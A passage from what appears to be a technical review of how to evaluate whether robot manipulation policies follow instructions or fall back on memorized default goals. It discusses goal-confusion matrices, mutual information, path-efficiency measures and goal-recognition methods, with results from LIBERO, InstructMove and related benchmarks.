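This is probably because each LIBERO-Object layout appeared in training with one task, while the LIBERO-Goal kitchen appeared with ten. Tasks are also largely predictable from the scene in RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark. On 24 RoboCasa tasks, Lian and colleagues found that a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of episodes, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

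But the requests were not equally new, because only the LIBERO-Goal ones had been part of training in the same scene. Hou and Zhao's data help separate the effect of novelty from that of the number of tasks per scene, because nine of their tasks are new requests in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen. The table combines the studies' success rates for pi-0.5.

| Scene | Request that training paired with this scene | Request new to this scene |
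|---|---|---|
| One trained task (LIBERO-Object) | 98.2% | 5.8% to 37.7% |
| Ten trained tasks (LIBERO-Goal) | 97% after a swap | 30.0% |

Results differed greatly between new and familiar requests in both rows. The number of tasks per scene made little visible difference to results on new requests. Learning ten tasks in one kitchen apparently taught pi-0.5 to switch among those ten, but did not make it reliable on an eleventh.

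This comparison is rough because the 30.0% comes from only 180 episodes, and the new LIBERO-Goal tasks may be harder than the new LIBERO-Object ones. Hou and Zhao also did not record what the robot did when it failed, so we can't tell how often it pursued a familiar goal.

Other results support the idea that the instruction works partly as a label for a memorized task. Jiang and colleagues replaced the object names in LIBERO-Goal instructions with random nouns, and pi-0.5 still completed the original task in 81.5% of episodes. With a completely random sentence, its success rate fell to 11.7%. The words around the nouns were often enough to identify one of the ten tasks. For example, "turn on" could identify the stove task without the word "stove". *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* found that altering LIBERO-Goal instructions led the robot to fall back on other behaviours from the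 demonstrations, even when those behaviours did not satisfy the request.

An evaluator who switches only between trained tasks could therefore mistake a robot that picks among ten learned behaviours for one that can follow requests in general. To tell the two apart, the evaluator can add a new, feasible request in the same scene. If the robot follows the trained requests but responds to the new one by doing a trained task, the instruction so far only selects among behaviours the robot has already learned.

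### What happens when the training data change

Comparing existing benchmarks can't show that the pairing of scenes and tasks causes the failure. Changing the training data is a better test, and several groups have tried it.

Fang and colleagues trained versions of pi-0.5 on twenty demonstrations of a scene's main task and zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative task. They then ran ten trials of each of four alternative tasks. The robot succeeded in 3 of the 40 trials when it had seen no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 when it had seen one of each, and 22 when it had seen two. A few examples that broke the link between scene and task had a large effect, but they also gave the robot practice at the alternative tasks, so greater skill could account for some of the improvement.

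Xie and Alanwar tried the opposite change, making the instruction redundant in a scene where the policy had needed it. They fine-tuned two copies of OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal. For one copy, they painted a square in the corner of every training picture, with a different colour for each task. When the square and the instruction disagreed, this copy completed the instructed task in 92% of episodes, almost the same as the 93% for the copy trained without squares. This result counts against the idea that a policy ignores the instruction whenever the picture identifies the task.

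Xie and Alanwar think that the pretrained model could already use the instruction, and that it fitted the data this way before it could learn to use the square. Models therefore sometimes use an instruction even when it is redundant. Xie and Alanwar describe their ordering of the LIBERO suites as a correlation, and this experiment failed to confirm the causal account. But a small coloured square is a much less natural cue than the layout of a table, so the causal account could still hold for ordinary scenes.

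Hou and Zhao added new tasks to existing scenes. pi-0.5's success on five new LIBERO-Spatial tasks rose from 0% to 28% when it trained on those tasks and one original task, but only to 4% when the training also included the other 39 original tasks. Because the policy had trained on the new tasks, the low scores may reflect difficulty in learning them. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether varied training teaches a robot to follow new requests.

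*CAST* (2025) gives more encouraging evidence. It compared two otherwise identical policies, one of which also trained on *counterfactual labels*, which are extra instructions paired with alternative actions. In robot navigation, the added labels improved instruction following by 27%. On a robot arm, the two policies performed similarly when the task was obvious from the picture. With distractors in the scene, the ordinary policy often wavered between plausible actions, and the policy with counterfactual labels succeeded twice as often.

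A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a policy on the same goals, with the same number of demonstrations per goal. One copy's demonstrations would show each goal in its own scene, and the other's would show every goal in several scenes. The experiment would then test both copies on the same requests, in scenes where neither had been trained on them. Any difference between the copies would be easier to attribute to the pairing of goals with scenes, because both would have had the same amount of training on each goal.

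### Scenes in which the request is always needed

*InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which the robot can never tell the goal from the picture alone. Each episode has at least two plausible goals, and exactly one matches the instruction. The robot may have to choose an object by category from six objects, by an attribute such as colour from three of the same kind, or by position from two of the same kind. Picking at random would give the right object about 17%, 33% and 50% of the time, respectively. In a fourth kind of task, both the object and its destination are ambiguous.

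Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned four policies on 100 demonstrations per task, with each object appearing about equally often. In the category and attribute tasks, pi-0.5 reached the requested object most often. GR00T N1.7 came second but rarely lifted the object. pi-0.5 did nearly as well with categories that were absent from the benchmark's training data as with familiar ones, so it handled new requests better here than in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen. This may be because InstructMove varies the objects and layouts too much for a policy to do well by memorizing ten sentences and ten movements. pi-0.5 may also have seen the new categories in pretraining, and picking up one object is simpler than many LIBERO-Goal tasks.

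The balanced training in InstructMove gives the robot little reason to associate a scene with one target, so its tests show whether the robot can use a request to choose between plausible goals. LIBERO-CF instead tests whether the robot can follow a request despite a conflicting habit it learned in training. A policy that does well on InstructMove could still develop such a habit if someone later fine-tuned it on one task per scene.

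## Scoring what the agent pursued as well as whether it succeeded

Evaluators can't tell from a success rate what an agent was pursuing after a goal swap or during a conflict episode. They can also give partial credit for progress towards the requested goal, or record which goal the agent went for. An agent that pursues its default goal can sometimes earn partial credit too, so the results depend on how each measure is defined.

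### From approach to completion

The table lists four common measures for a robot arm, from the most lenient to the strictest.

| Measure | What counts | How an agent pursuing its default goal can earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | The gripper comes within a set distance of the requested object | The default object stands close by, or the requested object lies on the way to it |
| Contact | The gripper touches the requested object | The arm brushes against it in passing |
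| Grasp | The gripper closes on the requested object and moves it | The robot picks up both objects, or takes whatever stands in a familiar place |
| Completion | The scene meets the success condition for the request | The default goal happens to meet the same condition |

Fang and colleagues' scores for touching the requested object are contact measures, while Guo and colleagues' Intent Score is closer to an approach measure.

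An episode that passes a strict measure usually passes the lenient ones too, but not always. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MANIPSCOPE*, tested twelve policies in 48 new scenes built with RoboTwin 2.0 resources. The success condition for one task, pressing a bell, checks only how close the gripper gets. In 26 of 35 sampled episodes, the robot succeeded although the simulator never recorded a force of 0.1 newtons or more on the bell. An evaluator who looked only for contact would conclude that the robot pursued nothing in those 26 episodes.

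Scoring only completion can also be too lenient. In a task where the robot had to choose the right bottle, an episode could count as a success even if the robot also carried off the wrong one. The wrong bottle moved at least 5 cm in 119 of the 574 successful episodes, and counting those episodes as failures lowers the success rate from 47.8% to 37.9%.

A graded measure gives a number between failure and success. *Normalized progress* is

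progress = 1 − (final distance / starting distance),

where both distances run from the gripper to the requested object. It is 1 at the object, 0 if the gripper ends no closer than it began, and negative if it ends further away.

Suppose the gripper starts 40 cm from the requested cup, but the agent goes to its default goal, a bowl. If the bowl is 5 cm from the cup, the agent's progress toward the cup is 1 − 5/40, or 0.875. If the bowl is 30 cm from the cup, its progress is 0.25. The agent ignores the cup in both scenes, so an average progress of 0.875 is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how far apart the goals were.

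Evaluators can prevent some of this by spacing the objects apart. If an approach means coming within a distance r of an object, the gripper cannot approach two objects at once when they are more than 2r apart. Evaluators can also compare the gripper's distances to all the candidate objects. Li and colleagues count an approach only if the gripper comes within 12 cm of an object, is at least 2 cm closer to it than to any alternative, has moved at least 3 cm towards it, and stays there for a fifth of a second.

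Reporting both distances is better than reporting only the difference between them. An arm that backs away from both objects, but faster from the bowl than from the cup, shifts the difference in favour of the cup without getting any closer to it.

### What reach shows when objects move around

Emukpere and colleagues used several of these measures together in what they call a task ladder, a series of tests in which object positions vary more and more. SmolVLA had to grasp one of five objects on a table. In the first three tests, each object stayed within its own region, and in the last it could be anywhere. "Reach" means the gripper ended within 5 cm of the requested object. The table gives percentages of 100 episodes.

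| Placement | Area in which an object can stand | Held the requested object at the end | Grasped any object at some point | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small jitter | 4 × 6 cm | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Medium jitter | 8 × 12 cm | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| Large jitter | 12 × 16 cm | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| Full randomization | 35 × 50 cm | 2 | 12 | 4 |

Under medium and large jitter, success was only 37% to 41%, but reach stayed at 93% to 100%. In most failures the arm grasped nothing (52 of 63 under medium jitter and 50 of 59 under large jitter). Default-goal collapse would have produced a low reach, because a default object would usually be in a different region from the requested one.

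However, the policy could achieve high reach without recognizing the object. Each object had its own region, so the policy could learn that "mug" means a certain part of the table. Under full randomization, the word no longer indicated a place, and reach fell to 4%. A gripper that stopped at a random point on the table would do about as well, since a circle with a 5 cm radius covers 4.5% of a 35 × 50 cm area.

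Emukpere and colleagues attribute the high reach to these regional cues, but the cues can't be the whole explanation. If objects were equally likely to be anywhere in their regions, an arm that always went to the middle of the correct region would end within 5 cm of the object in about 73% of episodes under medium jitter and 41% under large jitter. SmolVLA did much better. Most likely, it used the word to select the region and the camera image to guide the arm to whatever object was there. This also fits the 2% reach that Emukpere and colleagues found when they put objects in regions where they had never appeared in training.

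pi-0.5 shows how the measures can rank policies differently. Under large jitter it had a reach of 60% and a success rate of 10%, both far below SmolVLA's. Under full randomization, its reach of 16% was well above both SmolVLA's and the chance level.

The researchers conclude that the policies kept their grasping skill but failed to choose the right object. This is only partly convincing, because under full randomization SmolVLA grasped something in just 12% of episodes. Even with a single object on the table, and so no choice to make, it succeeded only 15% of the time. Adding a second object lowered success to 2%, so SmolVLA had difficulty with both grasping and choosing.

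### The goal-confusion matrix

Reach, contact and success measure behaviour against the requested goal. To find out which goal the agent pursued instead, the evaluator needs a *goal-confusion matrix*. Each row is a requested goal and each column is a goal the agent pursued, with a "none" column for episodes in which it pursued no recognizable goal. Episodes in which the agent pursued the requested goal fall on the diagonal.

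Suppose an evaluator is testing two agents trained on goals A, B, C and E, and predicted before the test that both would fall back on A. The evaluator requests the held-out goal D in 50 episodes and records where each agent ends. For simplicity, an agent that ends at a goal has also completed it.

| Requested D | Ended at A | B | C | D | E | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 34 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
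| Agent 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 30 |

Both agents succeed in 6 of 50 episodes, or 12%. Let n(D, z) be the number of episodes in which the agent ended at z when asked for D, and let N be the total, 50. The row gives three scores.

| Score | Formula | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful rate | n(D, D) / N | 6/50 = 12% | 6/50 = 12% |
| Default rate | n(D, A) / N | 34/50 = 68% | 4/50 = 8% |
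| Share of failures that go to the default | n(D, A) / (N − n(D, D)) | 34/44 = 77% | 4/44 = 9% |

Only Agent 1 has collapsed to its default goal. It ended at a wrong goal 39 times, 34 of them at A. Agent 2 ended at a wrong goal 14 times, four of them at A, which is about what we'd expect if it chose randomly among the four wrong goals. Agent 2 usually reached no goal, perhaps because it lacked the skill to reach D, though we can't tell from the matrix.

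The last score is unreliable when an agent rarely fails. An agent with 48 successes and two failures, both at A, would have a share of 100% but a default rate of only 4%, so evaluators should report both.

When Xie and Alanwar swapped goals on LIBERO-Object, pi-0.5 completed the default task in 42% of its failures (30 of every 72), while OpenVLA-OFT did so in nearly all of its failures. These figures count only completed tasks, so they leave out attempts in which the arm reached for the default object but dropped it.

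*MESA* condenses a row of the matrix differently. Its *language following rate* is

L = S / (S + D),

where S is the share of episodes in which the robot completed the requested task and D is the share in which it completed another feasible task in the scene. L is the chance that the task was the right one, given that the robot completed any task. For the invented agents it is 6/45, or 13%, and 6/20, or 30%.

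L leaves out episodes in which the agent completed no task, so a clumsy agent and a skilled one can get similar scores. On objects from categories missing from *MESA*'s training set, pi-0.5 had an L of 44.1% and a success rate of 26.4%, while GR00T N1.6 had an L of 42.5% and a success rate of 14.1%. If L pools all episodes, these figures imply that pi-0.5 completed a wrong task in about 33% of episodes and no task in about 40%, while GR00T N1.6 completed a wrong task in about 19% and no task in about 67%. L also treats all wrong tasks alike, so it does not show whether the agent kept returning to one default.

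Success rates on real tasks can hide differences as large as the one between the invented agents. In one of Li and colleagues' scenes, the robot had to pick up a block on a plate, and in another it had to pick up a block behind a can. The average success rate was below 10% in both, but the robot moved only a wrong object in 71.8% of the failures in the plate scene and moved nothing in 60.1% of those in the can scene.

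The other rows of the matrix show whether the collapse also occurs for other goals. If Agent 1 mostly ends at A whatever the evaluator requests, it ignores requests in general. If it goes to B, C and E when asked and ends at A only when asked for D, the collapse is limited to the held-out goal. Since default goals vary between scenes, each scene needs its own matrix.

### Summing up the matrix with mutual information

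Neuroscientists use the same kind of table to test how well the activity of nerve cells identifies a stimulus. Rows are the stimuli that the researchers presented, and columns are the stimuli that a computer program guessed from the recordings. They often summarize it by *mutual information*. For a requested goal G and a pursued goal Z, it is

I(G; Z) = Σ p(g, z) log₂ [p(g, z) / (p(g) p(z))],

where the sum runs over all cells of the matrix and p(g, z) is the share of episodes in a cell. It measures, in bits, how much an observer who sees only the pursued goal learns about the request. If every row has the same proportions, the observer learns nothing and I is zero. With k equally frequent requests, the maximum is log₂ k. *Population coding strategies in human tactile afferents*, a study of touch-sensing nerve fibres, divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1.

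Li and colleagues' data show what mutual information adds to a success rate. They asked two policies for either the red or the blue block in a scene that also contained a green one, and recorded which block the gripper touched first. The policies were Motus, which predicts video as well as actions, and a version of pi-0.5. They tested each policy on 20 arrangements of the blocks and on the same 20 with red and blue swapped.

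| Policy | Requested | Touched red first | Touched blue first | Touched green first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5 | Red | 37 | 1 | 2 |
| pi-0.5 | Blue | 8 | 32 | 0 |
| Motus | Red | 25 | 6 | 9 |
| Motus | Blue | 23 | 7 | 10 |

Motus touched the requested block first in 32 of 80 episodes and completed the task in all 32, for a success rate of 40%. These successes mostly came when the user happened to ask for the block Motus was going to take anyway, so they are weak evidence that it follows instructions. Its two rows are almost the same, and the mutual information is only 0.002 bits out of a possible 1 bit, compared with 0.54 bits for pi-0.5.

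A small table produces some mutual information by chance. For a table with r rows, c columns and N episodes, the expected amount is roughly (r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2), or 0.018 bits here. Motus's 0.002 bits is therefore no evidence that it used the request. Researchers can also estimate this bias by shuffling. *Rapid and long-lasting improvements in neural discrimination of acoustic signals* randomly re-paired stimuli and responses five times, recalculated the mutual information each time, and subtracted the average from the original value.

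As a measure of faithful pursuit, mutual information has several blind spots:

- An agent that always goes to B when asked for C, and to C when asked for B, gets the maximum score, because its behaviour reveals the request perfectly.
- An agent that always goes to A scores zero, and so does an agent that never moves.
- An agent that follows requests for A, B, C and E but always goes to A when asked for D scores 1.92 bits out of 2.32, or 83%, despite its complete collapse on the held-out goal.
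- Pooling scenes can inflate the score. Suppose an agent ignores its instructions but carries out the usual task in each of ten scenes, and the evaluator requests that task every time. The pooled matrix is perfectly diagonal and scores log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, although all the information comes from the scenes. Lian and colleagues avoid this by holding the scene fixed in their definition, and evaluators can do the same by calculating the score within each scene.

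For goal swaps, Li and colleagues use a stricter summary that also accounts for direction. In a scene with k candidate objects, they restart each starting state k times, requesting a different object each time, and report the share of states from which the policy first moved the right object under every request. A policy that always moves the same object first scores zero. One that picks at random follows all the requests with probability 1/kᵏ, which is 25% for two objects and 3.7% for three.

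This test covered ten scenes. Across ten policies, the robot followed every request from 39 of 1,000 starting states (3.9%), while random picking would have achieved 16%. From 68% of the states, the policy moved the same object first whichever request it was given, about twice the 33% expected from random picking. A GPT-6 agent that controlled the robot through software tools followed every request from 44 of 50 states, so the requests were feasible.

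These fixed preferences explain much of the variation in success between scenes. The twelve policies averaged a 77.0% success rate when they had to pick up the smaller of two blocks, which they usually took anyway. In the plate scene, where they preferred the other block, they averaged 1.2%.

One of RoboTwin's training tasks is to arrange three blocks by size, and the demonstrations always start with the smallest. In a further test, the researchers predicted beforehand that policies would default to moving the smallest block first, whatever the request. When asked for the largest block, eight policies moved the smallest first in 145 of 160 runs and the largest first in one.

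### When the label is wrong

A goal-confusion matrix can be misleading if it labels the robot's goal as the first object it touched. Li and colleagues recorded contact forces in 315 episodes from five policies and two tool-using agents. In 21 episodes, the robot first touched a wrong object but then succeeded. In 15 of those, the object moved less than 5 cm, so the robot had probably just bumped into it.

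To distinguish deliberate contact from accidental contact, they reran ten policies in twelve scenes and recorded the gripper at every step. They counted a grasp only if both fingers of one gripper touched the object for at least three consecutive readings, the gripper had closed by at least a tenth of its range, and the object moved at least 2 cm with it. Contact without a grasp counted as a push if the object moved at least 5 cm, and as a brush if it moved less. The table classifies each episode by its most serious contact with a wrong object.

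| Contact with a wrong object | 1,655 failed episodes | 745 successful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1,380 (83%) | 43 (5.8%) |
| Push | 58 (3.5%) | 17 (2.3%) |
| Brush | 92 (5.6%) | 248 (33%) |
| None | 125 (7.6%) | 437 (59%) |

The robot touched a wrong object in 41% of the successful episodes but grasped one in only 5.8%. Grasping is therefore a much better sign of pursuit than touching. But a robot that grasps a wrong object has not necessarily fallen back on its default. It may have misread the scene, and the object may not be the one the evaluator predicted.

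The strict rule misses attempts in which the arm goes for the default object but fails to close its gripper properly, so it understates how often the agent pursued the default. Some tasks also involve no grasp. Li and colleagues' other label, the first object that moves at least 5 cm, almost never applied in the bell task or in two tasks that used a hammer. For those tasks, an evaluator needs a label based on which object the arm approaches.

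Even complete records of movement can be ambiguous. Across eleven scenes, a wrong object moved at least 5 cm in 84.6% of failures. In more than half of those failures, the requested object also moved, and the logs did not record which moved first. These episodes belong in an "unclear" column, since the robot may have tried the requested object first or knocked it aside on the way to the wrong one.

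A learned grader may not solve the problem. *CriticHack* (2026) tested Robometer, a model that estimates from images whether a robot has carried out an instruction, on 3,584 recorded attempts to open a particular drawer. When the researchers replaced the instruction with "pick up the cup", all the scores fell close to zero, so Robometer responded to the kind of task. When they named the other drawer instead, scores rose for robots that had opened the originally requested drawer.

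They then subtracted each attempt's score under the other drawer's name from its score under the original instruction. If Robometer could tell the drawers apart, this difference would be larger for successes than for attempts that opened the wrong drawer. But a randomly chosen success had a larger difference than a randomly chosen wrong-drawer attempt only about 19% of the time, well below the 50% expected from chance. Before relying on such a grader, an evaluator should check its scores by hand on episodes in which the robot competently did the wrong task, because the grader has to distinguish these from successes.

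### A minimum set of scores

For each scene and request, an evaluator should report at least the following:

1. Completion counts for the requested goal, the default goal, other goals and none. These are the least ambiguous evidence of where the agent's behaviour led.

2. The number of episodes in which the agent pursued each goal, with separate columns for "none" and "unclear". For tasks that involve grasping, the label should be the first object that the robot grasps and moves. Completion counts alone would miss the 50 of Li and colleagues' 315 episodes in which the robot touched the right object first but then failed.

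3. The default rate and the share of failures that go to the default, next to the share expected from a random choice among the wrong goals. The evaluator should fix the labelling thresholds before the test, then repeat the scoring with other thresholds. Raising Li and colleagues' contact threshold tenfold, for example, changed the number of correct first touches by at most 3 in 35 for any system.

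4. For goal swaps, the share of starting states from which the agent followed every request, with the chance level. This exposes an agent like Motus, whose 40% success rate came almost entirely from a fixed preference.

5. The final distances to the requested goal and the default goal, at least for the episodes labelled "none" or "unclear". They can show that a robot with an empty gripper stopped beside the default object.

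Reporting mutual information is optional, because anyone can calculate it from the counts. The share of episodes in which the robot handles any object is also optional, but it is useful for judging skill. When Zhao and colleagues gave a policy an instruction that just said "object", it reached an object in every episode and lifted one in 66% of them. They counted none of these as successes, because the instruction had no single correct target.

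## Reading the agent's path for detours to familiar goals

Two episodes can end with the same object in the same place after very different movements. *DeRail* compares pairs of successful episodes in which pi-0.5 received a new instruction partway through a task. In one episode, the robot was told to push a plate and then to put the cream cheese in a bowl. It didn't turn far enough towards the cream cheese, missed its first grasp and had to approach again. A success rate and a goal-confusion matrix would both count that episode as an ordinary success.

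An agent can also visit its default goal first and still fulfil the request, like the game-playing agent that collected useless keys before it opened the last chests. Or it can drift towards the default goal, run out of time and complete nothing, which puts the episode in the "none" column. The evaluator has to record the agent's position at every step to find either kind of detour. Fang and colleagues' maps show only where the gripper closed, which is one point on each path.

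### How direct the path was

The usual measure of directness comes from research on robots that navigate through buildings. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended *success weighted by path length*, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ),

where N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. A direct success earns 1, and a success by a route twice as long as necessary earns 0.5.

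Suppose the requested goal D is 10 steps east of the start, and the familiar goal A is 4 steps north of it, at the end of a blind corridor. An agent that walks to A, comes back and goes on to D takes 4 + 4 + 10 = 18 steps where 10 would do, so its efficiency is 10/18, or 0.56. An agent that walks 4 steps into an empty blind corridor to the south, comes back and goes on to D has the same efficiency. Low efficiency shows that an agent took a detour, but to tell whether the detour was toward a familiar goal, the evaluator has to compare the agent's path with the paths to that goal.

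Low efficiency has other causes unrelated to the familiar goal. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that the shortest path is not always the fastest, since a robot on wheels may be quicker taking a wide curve than a tight turn. SPL also misses some hesitation, because stopping and turning towards A adds nothing to the length of the agent's path. The same detour also lowers SPL less on a longer route. Eight extra steps reduce the score to 0.56 if the shortest path has 10 steps, but only to 0.83 if it has 40. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) therefore warns against comparing SPL between sets of episodes with very different path lengths.

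Like an average success rate, an average SPL can be the same for agents that behave differently. An agent that succeeds directly in half of its episodes and fails in the rest has an SPL of 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but walks twice as far as it needs to. Anderson and colleagues suggest also reporting the distribution of ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ). If an agent visits A in a third of its successes, those episodes may form a separate cluster around 0.56. Failed episodes all score zero, so SPL can't show whether the agent drifted in them.

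Anderson and colleagues recommend that the agent signal when it has finished, and that the evaluator score its position at that moment. Otherwise an agent that passes through D on its way to the default goal, A, gets credit for D. Some studies separately report the *oracle success rate*, the share of episodes in which the agent came close enough to the goal at any time. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) interprets a large gap between this rate and ordinary success as difficulty in learning when to stop. In a conflict episode, the gap could also come from agents that pass D on their way to A. Calculating the oracle rate for A as well gives the share of episodes in which the agent visited A, wherever it stopped.

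### Comparing the path with a route to each goal

*Dynamic time warping* measures how far one path lies from another when the two have different lengths or speeds. It matches every point on each path with at least one point on the other, without ever going backwards, and chooses the matching with the smallest total distance. *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (2019) turned this total into a score between 0 and 1, called nDTW:

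nDTW = exp(−DTW(P, R) / (M × δ)),

where P is the agent's path, R is a reference path with M points, and δ is the distance at which an episode counts as a success. The usual δ for navigation is 3 metres, which *Data-Centric Recursive Self-Improvement for Navigation via Policy-Synchronized Language-Action Dual Bootstrapping* (2026) also uses. People who compared paths in the 2019 study preferred nDTW to other measures. A companion measure, SDTW, takes success into account too.

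In the example maze, let each step be one metre. The direct route to D has 11 points, including the start. The agent that visits A adds seven points off that route, at distances of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres, which add up to 16. Its nDTW is exp(−16/33), or 0.62. The agent that explores the southern corridor gets the same score, so the evaluator needs a second reference path, through A to D, to tell the two agents apart.

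| Agent's path | Steps | Efficiency | nDTW with the direct route to D | nDTW with the route via A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to D | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| To A, then to D | 18 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Into the southern corridor, then to D | 18 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Only the last column separates the two detours. It also shows why a single nDTW score means little, since the agent that never left the direct route still scores 0.76 against the detour. The evaluator should compare each path with several references and see which fits best.

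A robot arm has no obvious shortest path, because it has to rise over some objects and approach others from a particular side. Demonstrations of each task can serve as references instead. The evaluator needs several demonstrations per goal, because a good path can pass an obstacle on either side, and a single reference would penalize paths that take the other side. *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (2023) handles this by averaging over a collection of near-optimal paths to each candidate goal.

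### Inferring the goal from part of a path

An evaluator can also ask which goal would make the agent's path so far sensible. Researchers on *goal recognition* start by assuming that people tend to act optimally, as far as their knowledge and motor skills allow. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) calls this the principle of rationality. It implies, for example, that someone who has just walked away from the kitchen is probably not going there.

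For each candidate goal g, the extra cost of the path so far is

extra(g) = steps taken + remaining distance to g − original distance to g.

It is zero if every step followed a shortest path to g. The weight of the goal is then

weight(g) = prior(g) × exp(−b × extra(g)),

where the prior is the probability of the goal before the agent moved, and b expresses how strictly the agent is supposed to avoid wasted steps. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives probabilities.

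Suppose an agent in a different maze has taken 5 steps. Its distance to the requested goal D has gone from 10 to 11, and its distance to the default goal A from 9 to 4. The number of extra steps is 5 + 11 − 10 = 6 for D and 5 + 4 − 9 = 0 for A. With b = 0.5 and equal priors, D has a weight of exp(−3), or about 0.05, and A has a weight of 1. The probability of A is then 1/1.05, or about 95%, even though the agent has reached neither goal.

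The number of steps taken is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the evaluator compares goals. The evaluator only needs each goal's distance from the agent's current position and from its starting position. If distances are measured along the corridors, the agent's choice between equally short routes doesn't matter, because none of them adds extra steps.

The evaluator should repeat the calculation throughout the episode. In the first maze, when the agent that visits A arrives there after 4 steps, the calculation gives a 98% probability that it is pursuing A. By the time the agent reaches D, its path implies 8 extra steps if the goal is D and 28 if the goal is A, so D gets almost all the probability. An evaluator who looked only at the last position would miss the detour, which shows up as a rise and fall in the probability for A.

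The main objection is that the answer depends on the evaluator's inputs. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023) defines the problem with the set of possible goals and their priors given in advance, and *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) describes b as a parameter that someone tunes to how optimal they judge the agent to be. The 95% is quite sensitive to the goal set, the priors and b.

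| Assumptions | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| b = 0.5, equal priors, only A and D | 95% |
| b = 0.1 instead | 65% |
| Prior of 10% for A and 90% for D instead | 69% |
| A third goal F added, beyond A on the same route | 49% |

The last row matters most for tests of familiar goals. An arm that moves towards the default object may be heading for something behind it, or for the place where the requested object stood in training. If the evaluator leaves that place off the list, its share goes to whichever listed goal lies nearest to the same route. The value of b is easier to defend, because the evaluator can measure how much agents stray when given a familiar request in its usual scene, and choose b to fit those paths before looking at the conflict episodes.

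### Allowing for an agent with no goal

The probabilities add up to one, so a goal can get a high probability even if it explains the path poorly. If the agent in the 5-step example had wandered, and its distance to A had only gone from 9 to 8, it would have taken 4 extra steps for A and 6 for the other goal. A would still get 73%.

Langosco and colleagues allow for this in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization, which compares a goal-seeking explanation of the agent's path τ with one that needs no goal. The first averages over reward functions R, and the second over *devices* d, which are fixed rules for reacting to observations:

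p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R), summed over reward functions,

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d), summed over devices.

If p_agent is the larger of the two, the evaluator can ask which reward function the policy seems to pursue, with

p(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) × prior(R).

This is the same calculation as the one with A and D. A common choice for p(τ | R), which Langosco and colleagues mention, makes it proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the total reward along the path. If every step reduces the total reward by b, each additional step multiplies a path's probability by exp(−b).

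They tried the definition on a 20 × 20 grid, with four kinds of path generated by script. A smaller negative logarithm means the explanation fits better.

| Scripted path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the training position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
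| Random steps from an unfamiliar start, unless the path meets the memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal in its new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The comparison identifies the wandering path, so it can separate a loss of skill from the pursuit of some goal. It gives the same value, 0.9999, to the path to the old position and the path to the new one. Only the reward, or the calculation over individual goals, distinguishes those two paths.

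For this test, Langosco and colleagues modelled an agent that makes a random move with probability ε and averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so they didn't have to choose one level of rationality. They could also easily list the candidate goals, since a goal could only be a square on the grid. Neither solution carries over easily to a robot in a kitchen. They acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable. The test was also easy because the goal-seeking paths were perfect shortest paths, which trained agents rarely produce.

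### Changing the request partway through

Swapping the goal before the agent starts moving shows which task it chooses. If the evaluator changes the request later, the path shows whether the agent can leave one task for another. *DeRail* tested this on five policies in two ways.

In the first test, the robot started in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen with one instruction and received a different one after 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps. The researchers ran each of the 90 ordered pairs of tasks once at each switch time. They discarded any movements the policy had already planned under the first instruction, because carrying them out would have looked like persistence. The robot then had 300 steps to complete the new task.

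The second test used CALVIN, another robot simulator, with three coloured blocks to lift and a button to press. The researchers trained the policies on 50 demonstrations of each task. They then placed the arm at an early, middle or late point on a scripted path towards one object and asked for another. At each stage, every policy started from the same 240 states and requests, whereas in the kitchen a faster policy had got further with the old task by step 25. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot completed the new task.

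| Policy | Kitchen, step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 | CALVIN, early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1 | 22.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| pi-0 | 72.2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 13.3 | 22.1 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| pi-0.5 | 90.0 | 73.3 | 52.2 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| FastWAM | 82.2 | 56.7 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4 | 82.2 | 67.8 | 58.9 | 25.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 |

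No policy did better after a later change than after an earlier one. The policies had trained on both tasks in every pair, so the requests themselves were familiar.

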